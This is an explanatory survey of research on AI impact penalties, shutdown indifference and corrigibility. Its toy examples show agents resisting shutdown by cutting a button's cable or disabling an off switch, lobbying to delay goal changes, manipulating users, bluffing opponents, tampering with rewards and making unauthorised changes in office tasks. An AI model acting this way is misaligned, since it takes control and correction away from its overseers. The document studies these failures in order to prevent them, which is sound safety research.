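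*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested this limitation with two small games. In one, an agent is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and it chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the move and then decides whether to attack. The agent gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If it always defends, the opponent never attacks and the agent averages 2.9 points. If it honestly retreats when weak, the opponent attacks it then and it averages 2.8, so bluffing scores slightly higher. The researchers then removed the effect of the agent's move on the opponent's decision during training. That left only the point for the suitable move, and the agent learned to be honest.

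In the other game, the agent sees a number that its partner has to guess, and it usually earns points when the guess is right. One time in ten, it can earn more by getting the partner to make a particular wrong guess. All its points depend on influencing the partner, so when Sahbane and colleagues removed that influence, every policy scored the same and the agent learned nothing.

They had more success with a *shield*, a program that checks each new policy for deception during training and keeps the best one that passes. With the shield, the agent learned the best honest policy in both games. But the shield checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games, and it needed a safe policy to start from. It also needed a definition of the bad kind of influence, and path-specific objectives are attractive mainly when nobody can supply one.

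### Penalising impact

A penalty can apply even to influence that the agent has no incentive to exert. Designers can't list every harmful effect, so researchers have looked for a general measure of how much an agent changes the world.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a very powerful AI could make paperclips by seizing the Earth's resources, or filter spam by shutting down the internet. They propose giving it the utility *U* = *u* − μ*R*, where *u* scores the task, *R* measures the AI's impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put a ceiling on *u* that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, but none on *R*. Without a ceiling on *u*, the AI might accept a huge penalty in return for an even larger number of paperclips.

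"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" measures an AI's impact by comparing the world with one in which the AI never came on. In its example, the start signal has to cross an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so both worlds are possible. The paper notes that the comparison isn't quite clean, because people who found the AI still off would probably try again.

The main difficulty in penalising influence is that everything the AI does eventually has some physical effect on everything else, including trivial effects such as slightly moving a few atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They then compare how probable each combination of values is with the AI on and with it off. A few extra paperclips would make no noticeable difference,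 but they hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities.

The penalty counts only changes that the AI could have predicted. In one of their examples, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this happens to decide a very close election. They consider this low impact because many minor events could have swung such a vote. They note that an AI's limited foresight makes their approach easier. An AI that could foresee the apricots' effect would have to include the election in its penalty.

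A low-impact AI is also discouraged from having large effects that people want. *high impact from low impact*, an online post, describes a hypothetical asteroid that will hit the Earth unless somebody aims a laser at it correctly. Saving the planet is a large impact, so a low-impact AI has a reason to withhold the asteroid's coordinates. The post proposes asking two AIs for one coordinate each and having each assume that the other's answer will arrive scrambled. Each AI then expects the laser to miss whatever it says, so it expects giving the correct coordinate to have little impact. Both answer correctly, and the laser hits. The solution relies on each AI planning with an assumption that its designers know to be false.

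### Measuring what remains possible

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures an agent's impact by which states it can still reach afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase is penalised because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Designers weigh this penalty against the task's reward. It should be large enough to make the agent walk around a vase, but small enough to let it break eggs for an omelette.

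The simplest version of the penalty depends only on whether the agent could still return to some reference state. It is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because the agent can't go back in either case. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, the agent had to move a box and could push it either to the side or into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. Both moves made it impossible to restore the original arrangement exactly, so both carried the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter route by pushing the box into the corner. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which averages the loss of reachability over all states. Pushing the box into the corner makes far more states unreachable than pushing it to the side, so with this penalty the agent pushed it to the side.

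Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. Their agent has a main task and a set of *auxiliary goals*, and it pays for changing how well it could achieve them:

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for action *a* in state *s*. *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal *i* after taking that action, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The formula averages the changes over the *N* auxiliary goals, though other scalings are possible. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

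Suppose the recommender in the news app has two auxiliary goals, getting clicks on politics and getting clicks on sport. If it does nothing, it could achieve click rates of 0.5 on politics and 0.6 on sport. If it shows B or C, many users become extreme, and it could then achieve 0.7 on politics but only 0.4 on sport. Each ability changes by 0.2, so the average change is 0.2. Showing A changes neither ability. Suppose also that λ is 1 and that article C, like A, gets the same click rate from everyone.

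| Article | Actual click rate | Score with opinions fixed | Click rate minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Each column has a different winner. The penalty rules out C as well as B because it applies to any change in what the recommender could do, whether or not the change helps get clicks. But if λ were 0.4, B would score 0.62 and win.

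The penalty doesn't require telling a recommender that extreme opinions are bad. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls it surprising that even randomly generated auxiliary goals lead to cautious but effective behaviour. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner gave a possible reason, which is that an agent's abilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, a broken robot can't do anything, so preserving its ability to pursue random goals may also preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. He added that a single auxiliary goal was enough in later experiments with larger environments.

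*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) and *Low impact agency* (2023) both treat relative reachability and attainable utility preservation as members of one family. In its original form, relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. Krakovna and colleagues found that this difference can affect whether an agent allows itself to be shut down. In one test world, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. When impact was measured against a world in which the agent had done nothing, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents also penalised for gains left it alone. An agent that does nothing there gets switched off and can't achieve anything, so staying on counts as a large gain in ability. However, penalising gains also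 discourages an agent from making improvements that people want.

### Holding the world still and undoing good work

Every penalty of this kind compares the agent's world with a baseline. An obvious choice is the world as it was when the agent started, but then the agent is also penalised for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and touching the sushi does not get it there any faster. But eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with either relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took it off the belt to keep the customer from eating it.

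The agent can instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent no longer gains by interfering. But it may now gain by undoing its own success. In another test world, a vase on a moving belt will smash at the end unless the agent lifts it off, which earns a reward. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from that world at every later step. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, gave the example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

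Turner's method uses the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is the world as it would be at each step if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalised once for saving the vase, when it gets the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability and attainable utility penalties with this baseline avoided both the sushi and the vase problems and kept the box out of the corner. To catch delayed effects, the agent has to compare what would follow from taking the action and from skipping it if it did nothing afterwards. Otherwise it could put a vase on the belt without a penalty, because the vase would still be whole when the comparison was made.

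This baseline has its own problem, because it can penalise an agent for preventing damage that its earlier action would otherwise cause. Filan described an example from later work by Krakovna in which an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent shuts the door. Doing nothing at this point means leaving the door open, so shutting it counts as an impact and is penalised. Turner pointed out that if the agent looks ahead, it is also penalised for opening the door, even if it always intended to shut it.

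Filan suggested two ways to distinguish the door case from the cancer cure case. An agent could offset what the wind does but not what people do, or it could offset the effects of steps it took only as a means to its goal but not the effects of achieving the goal. Turner expected both to become messy and to leave loopholes in unusual cases. He said he didn't yet understand the problem well enough to know whether a clean solution exists.

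Doing nothing can itself be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an AI driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the AI's impact is measured against that crash, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee all over the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. The designers could use "keep following the road" as the baseline instead, but that baseline is specific to this task, and they wanted a measure that would work for any task.

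### Whose options, and how large a penalty

Attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own abilities, whereas someone who loses a vase cares about what they themselves can no longer do. Filan raised this with Turner, who replied that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. He argued that if people can still correct the robot, its abilities are partly theirs, since they can tell the robot to use them. He agreed that this assumes the robot will accept correction.

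*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also observes that these penalties protect the agent's own options. It gives priority to the people affected instead. The agent first rules out actions that would cause them unacceptable harm, then chooses among the rest according to its own objective. This protects the right party, but the designers again have to define harm.

By 2021, Turner still thought penalties could help with practical problems, such as a robot that breaks things, but he was pessimistic about using them to make very powerful AI safe. He compared λ to a knob that sets how much impact an AI may have. Even if the knob worked perfectly, competition would push companies to turn it up a little further than their rivals, and one company that turned it too far could do great harm. The penalty also does nothing to ensure that a trained system adopts the objective its designers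 wrote. He thought the greatest danger from a powerful AI was that it would take power from people, and he leaned towards thinking that no clean penalty within the framework of maximising utility would prevent this. He thought attainable utility preservation could help an agent accept being switched off in some settings, but offered little protection against the agent manipulating people into leaving it on.

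Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the form of the penalty but doesn't try to calculate what the agent could achieve. Instead, it takes scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and penalises an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a safe default, such as deferring to a person. The weight of the penalty rises after a harmful result and falls after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati prove that this keeps the long-run rate of harmful results at or below a target the user sets. In a coding test, weaker overseers using this method constrained a stronger model that was working against them. This answers the technical question of how to set λ, but somebody still has to choose the target, so it doesn't remove the competitive pressure that worried Turner. The method also depends on detecting harm, since an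 undetected failure doesn't raise the weight.

Side effects are already common in AI agents that use software tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 leading models on 201 simulated office tasks and counted changes the user hadn't authorised. These occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. They were most frequent when the instructions were ambiguous, but the average was still 8.4% on clear tasks with built-in traps. The figures don't separate changes that helped the agent with its task from incidental ones, and a path-specific objective would remove the motive only for the first kind.

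The benchmark specifies what the agent may change in each task, rather than using a general measure of impact. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of agents' actions, also uses a list, which includes financial ledgers, databases, messages to other people and security permissions. An action has a side effect if it changes something on the list, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't quickly and cheaply reverse the change by itself. Such lists are practical for office software, where the items are known and the system records most changes to them. A user's opinions are much harder to protect this way, because no log records what they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

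## Making an agent indifferent to being shut down

An order to shut down is easy to record, unlike a change in a user's opinions. Researchers have therefore tried to write objectives that make an agent indifferent to this one event, so that it gains nothing by preventing or provoking the order.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent with a shutdown button. They don't expect anyone to fit such a button to an advanced AI, but use it as a small model of correction in general. Making a simple machine stop at the press of a button is easy. The difficulty starts when a machine is capable enough to consider disabling the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building other machines that have no button. They look for an objective that meets five requirements:

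1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to.
4. It has an incentive to build new agents only if those agents also obey shutdown orders.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal task.

Their informal description of corrigibility adds that an agent should repair a broken safety measure, or at least report the fault.

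Soares and colleagues reject two quick fixes. The first is to penalise deception and interference with the shutdown button. This leaves the agent with a reason to look for another way to avoid being shut down. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The second is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent that is trying to satisfy people, but is unsure what satisfies them, might study which drugs work best. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

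### A fixed reward for shutting down

Suppose a warehouse robot is about to start a job worth 10. There is a 40% chance that the manager will press its shutdown button first, and a robot that has shut down scores 0. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. It could instead cut the button's cable, which takes time and lowers the value of the job by 1. No press would then reach the robot, so it would score 9. Because 9 is more than 6, the robot cuts the cable.

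The owners could reward the robot for shutting down. If shutdown after a press scores *c*, leaving the button alone is worth 6 + 0.4*c*, which is still less than 9 when *c* is below 7.5. But a reward above 10 gives the robot a reason to seek shutdown. If it could make the manager certain to press the button by knocking over a shelf, it would score *c*, which is then more than 6 + 0.4*c*. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems are general. If the reward is low enough, an agent will do better by sacrificing some of its score to make a press less likely, and if the reward is high enough, it will do better by sacrificing some to make a press more likely. They warn that an agent with too high a reward for shutdown might do harm on purpose so that people would shut it down.

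In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) considers this danger less serious and defends giving an AI the goal of shutting down. An AI with this goal would press its own off-button if it could reach it, and if it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut down instead of harming people.

Any payment between 7.5 and 10 is safe in the warehouse, but this range shrinks if interfering lowers the agent's score by less. If cutting the cable lowered the score by only 0.1, the lower limit would be 9.75. The range also moves when the value of the job changes. If the payment is 10 and the job turns out to be worth 20, leaving the button alone scores 16 and cutting the cable scores 19. If the job is worth only 5, leaving the button alone scores 7 and knocking over the shelf scores 10.

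Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated this problem with an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 units of utility for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, after which it earns utility only from electric cars. It can also use some of its capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent lobbied to delay the press when each electric car earned 1.5 units afterwards, and to bring it forward when each earned 2.5. It did not lobby when each earned exactly 2. Designers would have to set this figure before switching the agent on, because the agent could lobby people who chose it at the time of the press.

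### Letting the agent calculate the payment

In *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, the agent calculates the payment itself. Soares and colleagues write a version of it as

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

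Here *U*<sub>N</sub> scores the normal task, *U*<sub>S</sub> scores how well the agent shuts down, and *a* is what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The correction *f*(*a*) adds the score the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button and subtracts the score it expects for shutting down. The agent then expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button.

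If the robot leaves the button alone, the correction is 10 − 0 = 10, so its expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0 + 10) = 10. If it cuts the cable, pressing the button has no effect and the robot scores 9.

| | Leave the button alone | Cut the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 6 | 9 |
| With the correction | 10 | 9 |

The robot now has no reason to cut the cable, and it still stops when the manager presses the button. Suppose *U*<sub>S</sub> is 0 for stopping and −5 for carrying on. The correction depends only on what the robot did before the press, so it is 10 in either case. Stopping therefore scores 10 and carrying on scores 5.

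An engineer could instead try to make the robot believe nobody will ever press the button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, objects that this belief is hard to define and that false beliefs could be dangerous in a very intelligent system. Utility indifference changes the robot's values but not its beliefs, so the robot can know that the chance of a press is 40%. But Soares and colleagues prove that, until somebody presses the button, the robot acts exactly as if it were sure nobody would.

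A robot that plans this way has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the cable is already broken, and repairing it would lower the value of the job from 10 to 9.9. The robot scores higher by leaving it broken, so it does. It won't give up any value for a repair, however bad the fault is. If the switch that cuts power to the motors were broken instead, the robot would receive the order but couldn't stop, and would score −5. The correction would then rise from 10 to 15, which cancels the loss.

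The same thing happens when an agent builds something new. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy construction machinery. It wouldn't delay its project even slightly to make the machinery obey shutdown orders, so it fails the fourth requirement. Arbital's *Utility indifference* defines the term to include wanting to preserve the switch, and the formula above doesn't meet that definition.

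### Changing the agent's goal

People may want to give an agent a new goal instead of stopping it. If the agent is supposed to learn its goals from people, it may try to influence what they teach it, which Armstrong calls *motivated value selection*. In his example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask a person which is right. If it doesn't ask, causing three deaths has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it can foresee that the answer will be "cake", asking would lead it to bake one cake, which is worth only 1, so it does better by not asking.

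Armstrong works out a condition that would prevent this. None of the agent's actions may change how likely it expects to think each goal is later on, and this must still hold given any further fact. He says it isn't clear how to design such an agent, so he uses compensation instead. An agent that switches from goal *u* to goal *v* receives

$$U = v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{switch}] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{no switch}]$$

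This is the same correction as before, with the new goal in place of shutdown. Armstrong shows that the agent pursues *u* fully until the switch and *v* fully afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. He assumes that the agent can produce only a limited amount of utility, and that the order to switch passes through a random device with a tiny chance of blocking it, which gives "no switch" a definite meaning. But the agent will sacrifice anything it might value later for the slightest gain now. Armstrong also accepts that an indifferent agent may dismantle its own off-button for raw materials, so he thinks indifference needs more active measures alongside it.

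Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, applies the idea to an agent that acts over many steps and accepts new reward functions through a terminal. When people upload a new function, a *balancing term* adds the reward the agent would have expected under the old function and subtracts the reward it expects under the new one. Suppose the car factory builds ten cars at each of three steps, with no discount for delay. Without an update, it receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car, or 60 in total. If people switch it to electric cars after the first step, it receives 20 for the petrol cars and then 1 for each electric car, or 20 over the last two steps. The balancing term adds 40 − 20 = 20, which brings the total back to 60.

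In Holtman's first simulation, an agent with the balancing term never lobbied to delay the update, whereas an agent without it did. But the balanced agent also planned as if the update would never come. In one run, just before the update, it interrupted production to install equipment for making petrol cars, but never used it. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness".

The agent lobbied again when Holtman gave people a second way to intervene. If the factory kept building petrol cars after the update, people would assume there was a fault and disable the machinery that made them. The agent obeyed the update, so people had no need to do this. But the agent calculates the balancing term from what would have happened if it had kept following the old reward function, and in that case people would have disabled the machinery. The agent could therefore increase the balancing term by lobbying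 to delay them. It lobbied at some levels of lobbying power, though not at the highest ones.

Holtman's proofs assume that the terminal works properly. One of them also assumes that the signal inside the agent's computer affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. The agent is indifferent to that signal but not necessarily to the terminal that sends it, so it might still take the terminal apart for spare parts.

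### Interruptions during training

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid being stopped, even if its designers never thought about shutdown. Suppose the warehouse robot scores 10 for reaching the loading bay through a corridor past the manager's office and 8 for reaching it by a longer route. The manager stops the robot on 40% of its trips through the corridor, and it scores 0 on those trips.

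Sarsa, a common learning method, estimates the value of each step partly from what the robot actually did next. Its estimate for the corridor is therefore 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the robot learns to take the long way round. Q-learning, another common method, bases its estimate on the best action available next, whether or not the robot took it. When the manager stops the robot in the corridor, Q-learning assigns a value of 0 to stopping there but doesn't lower its estimate for carrying on. Its estimate for the corridor stays at 10, so the robot keeps using the corridor.

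Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this difference in 2016. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns a policy that would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains. They proved that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa needs only a simple change, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one in which the agent can disable interruptions by stepping on a button, which a safely interruptible agent has no reason to do.

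The proof treats an interruption as an action that somebody forces on the agent. If shutdown were instead an event that happens to robots in the corridor, like a falling crate, Q-learning would learn to avoid the corridor too. The proof also requires the agent to keep exploring, so people can't interrupt it all the time. The guarantee covers only what the agent learns in the long run, so the agent may avoid interruptions in the meantime.

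Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference for tasks with many steps. Like utility indifference, it has the weakness of giving a robot no reason to keep its off-switch working, because the robot learns to act as if nobody will stop it again.

### Preparing for both cases

Utility indifference can also give an agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects a score of 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button is then not pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent expects 10 in that case. The correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.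 This form of managing the news could be dangerous, because an agent that couldn't reach its button might plan to do damage whenever it got bad news, so that people would press the button for it.

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) describes and criticises *causal indifference*, in which the agent considers what would happen if something outside its control settled whether the button goes down. Taylor imagines a hidden mechanism that very rarely jams the button and, equally rarely, presses it automatically. The objective counts only these rare cases, scoring the normal task if the mechanism jams the button and shutdown if the mechanism presses it. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in either case, so the agent has no reason to do so. But it has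 a reason to prepare for both cases, for example by gathering resources and putting off important decisions until it sees whether the button has gone down.

Carey and Everitt write the two methods in a way that makes them easy to compare. Before any order arrives, a utility-indifferent agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no order}]$$

and a causally indifferent agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no order})] + \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{order})]$$

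The first expression treats the absence of an order as evidence about everything else, including the coin. In the second, "do" means that the calculation directly sets whether the order is given and leaves the order's causes as they were. So the chance of heads stays at 50% whether or not the agent builds the arm, and the agent gains nothing by building it. The second expression also includes a term for shutting down, which gives the agent a reason to be able to stop.

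Suppose the warehouse robot gives each case a fixed weight of one half, even though the real chance of a press is 40%. The scores below use the same penalties as before, with −5 for failing to stop after an order.

| What the robot does | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a working button alone | 10 | 5 |
| Cuts the cable | 9 | 4.5 |
| Leaves a broken cable | 10 | 5 |
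| Repairs the cable | 9.9 | 4.95 |
| Leaves a broken motor switch | 10 | 2.5 |
| Repairs the motor switch | 9.9 | 4.95 |

Neither robot cuts the cable, but only the causally indifferent one repairs the motor switch, because it plans for a case in which it has to stop. It doesn't repair the cable, because it plans as if the order will arrive whatever state the cable is in. Causal indifference therefore gives an agent a reason to maintain the equipment it needs to obey an order, but not the equipment that delivers the order. Designers could instead set an earlier event in the robot's calculation, such as the manager's hand pushing the button, and the robot would then need a working cable. But it would still have no reason to help the manager decide well whether to push.

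Taylor points out two other problems. The first is that the agent will accept bad bets. Suppose the manager always shouts when he is about to press the button, and only then. When the robot considers the case with no press, it still gives the shouting a 40% chance, because it assumes there is no press without updating its beliefs about whether he shouted. Now offer it a ticket that pays 5 if the manager shouts and no press follows. The robot values the ticket at 2 and would buy it for 1, even though it can never pay out.

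The second problem resembles the return of lobbying in Holtman's factory. If people push the button and it jams, they may try to stop the agent another way, such as with bombs, which is Taylor's example. The agent gives half its weight to the case where the button doesn't go down, so it has a reason to prevent the bombing, perhaps by manipulating people beforehand. Telling people not to use bombs if the button fails seems fragile and unrealistic to Taylor. Holtman's agent and this one both plan for a world where an order has no effect, which gives them a reason to weaken people's other means of control.

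*Absolutist AI* (2023) concludes that balancing an agent's indifference is nearly impossible. That seems too strong for the toy examples, where the formulas balance exactly. The more serious problem is that an agent can be perfectly indifferent to the shutdown button and still have reason to do things that leave people with less control.

### What people need besides indifference

An indifferent agent may obey every order and still leave its user unable to give the right ones. Carey and Everitt therefore define *shutdown instructability*, which has three conditions. The agent must be *obedient*, shutting down whenever the user tells it to. It must ensure that the user is *vigilant*, asking for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for them. And it must be *cautious*, so that shutting it down would do no harm on average. Without the last condition, an agent could avoid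 shutdown by making itself indispensable.

They prove that an agent meeting all three conditions doesn't make its user worse off on average. They also show that obedience and vigilance keep the user in control if the user comes to want something different. Letting the agent run would still be at least as good for the user as shutting it down, provided the change didn't make the user less vigilant.

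Both kinds of indifference can meet these conditions, but only with further assumptions. For utility indifference, Carey and Everitt assume that the agent will still be able to obey a shutdown order, whatever it has done beforehand. For causal indifference, they need to assume only that the agent has some way to stay able to obey, because it then has a reason to choose that option. Both proofs also assume that an indifferent agent will leave its user vigilant.

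Carey and Everitt give an example in which this assumption fails. An AI system can slightly improve its score on its normal task by manipulating its user. Half the time, the user would be better off shutting the system down, but a manipulated user may not ask for this. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the user and then obey whatever order they receive. The result averages −1/4 for the user, where 0 is neutral. Neither agent manipulates the user in order to avoid shutdown, so the influence is incidental and indifference doesn't prevent it.

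Designers could impose obedience, vigilance and caution directly, as constraints on the agent. Carey and Everitt prove that this works whenever some policy satisfies all three. But vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the user. If designers could specify that exactly, they could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. In practice they would have to approximate it. Carey and Everitt suggest that AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the user to support vigilance, and that impact penalties could encourage caution.

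### Successors and maintenance

Indifference may be enough for a robot that builds nothing and has people to maintain its shutdown button, but not for an agent that writes software, starts other agents or maintains its own equipment. Designers could include maintenance in the normal task. If an intact cable were worth 0.5, a utility-indifferent robot would repair it, because doing so would bring its score to 9.9 + 0.5 = 10.4. The designers would have to reward the intact cable rather than the act of repairing it, since otherwise the robot might break the cable to mend it. They would also have to anticipate each part that could fail.

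A causally indifferent agent would make construction machinery stoppable without being separately instructed to, but only if *U*<sub>S</sub> counts the machinery as part of what must shut down. Soares and colleagues warn that shutdown is hard to define. Stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling a half-finished building could keep parts of the agent running for days.

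Designers would also have to decide how much effort the agent should put into staying easy to stop. With a penalty of 5 for failing to stop, the causally indifferent robot would give up as much as half the value of its job to repair the motor switch. The proof by Carey and Everitt uses a much larger penalty, which grows as the chance of failure shrinks. For a job worth 10 and a 0.1% chance of failing to stop, the penalty would have to exceed 20,000. An agent with that penalty would abandon the whole job to remove that 0.1% chance. Soares and colleagues had already warned against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what it had to give up, because it might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

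Holtman claimed in 2019 to have met all five requirements, including the one about new agents, as long as nothing in the agent's world is strong enough to break its safety features. The agent has an incentive to protect the main parts of the mechanism that lets people change its goals. But a revised version of the paper describes a case in which an agent satisfies every requirement and is still less corrigible than people would want. Soares and colleagues thought a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, though they didn't know what could replace it.

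## Corrigibility by changing how actions are compared

Later researchers have tried to make agents corrigible by changing how the agents compare actions. Some began by proving that the usual ways of comparing actions fail.

### Why an ordinary agent takes sides

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. He proves that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six assumptions behind the proof:

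1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It likes a higher chance of the option it prefers.
4. It doesn't care about moving probability between options it is indifferent between.
5. It plans by predicting what it would choose at the next step and working backwards.
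6. It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

The sixth assumption rules out an agent that dislikes tampering with buttons in itself. Thornley doubts that anyone could train this dislike reliably, partly because people's wishes help decide what counts as resisting shutdown. For example, a robot is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its owner, but not if it does so by doing good work.

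In the warehouse, the range of safe payments for shutting down shrinks as the cost of interfering falls. If interfering cost nothing, only a payment of exactly 10 would work. With that payment, the robot would cut the cable if the job turned out to be worth 10.01 and provoke a press if it turned out to be worth 9.99.

A second theorem generalizes this point, assuming that the agent's preferences are *complete*. Roughly, this means that whenever the agent has no preference between two options, the slightest improvement to one of them will create a preference. Such an agent will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) compares the balance designers would need to a knife edge.

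### When one reward function isn't enough

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, considers agents that maximise a single sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The agents may not be able to observe everything about their situation. His negative result covers environments with three features:

- a shutdown action, after which the agent's reward is 0 for ever;
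- a tampering action, which permanently replaces the agent's reward with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward;
- some states that people regard as catastrophic but in which the agent's reward is positive.

Nayebi proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five of the 2015 requirements across this class of environments. Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. An agent that never tampers can earn at most 10 in total. If it tampers at once and receives 2.1 at every later step, it earns 18.9, even if it gets nothing while tampering. Shutting down is also a poor choice for an agent in a catastrophic state, since it could keep earning a positive reward by staying there.

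Much of the problem follows directly from these assumptions. The result doesn't cover designs that give every catastrophe a negative reward or put the reward mechanism out of the agent's reach. It is therefore a warning about what happens when designers fail to do either, but it doesn't establish how often they will fail. It also assumes that the agent gives later rewards some weight, so it doesn't apply to a myopic objective.

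### Comparing only histories of equal length

Thornley's solution is to give up completeness. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a *trajectory* is everything an agent goes through up to its shutdown. He abbreviates this condition to POST. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

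Thornley argues that such preferences are common. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always take mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function fits these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, but mint with chips would need more than plain mint. A POST-agent's preferences have a wider gap than this person's, because no improvement to a long trajectory, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a short one.

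This seems to imply that a POST-agent would decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent is never sure how long it will run. Whatever it does, it gives every possible length some probability, because no evidence could raise a probability of zero. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore two gambles over the same set of lengths, and a POST-agent can have preferences between such gambles.

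If an ice-cream shop chooses each customer's flavour by spinning a wheel, a customer with no preference among the flavours won't give the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley expects competent agents to behave in the same way, and he proves that a POST-agent that does so will be *neutral*, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

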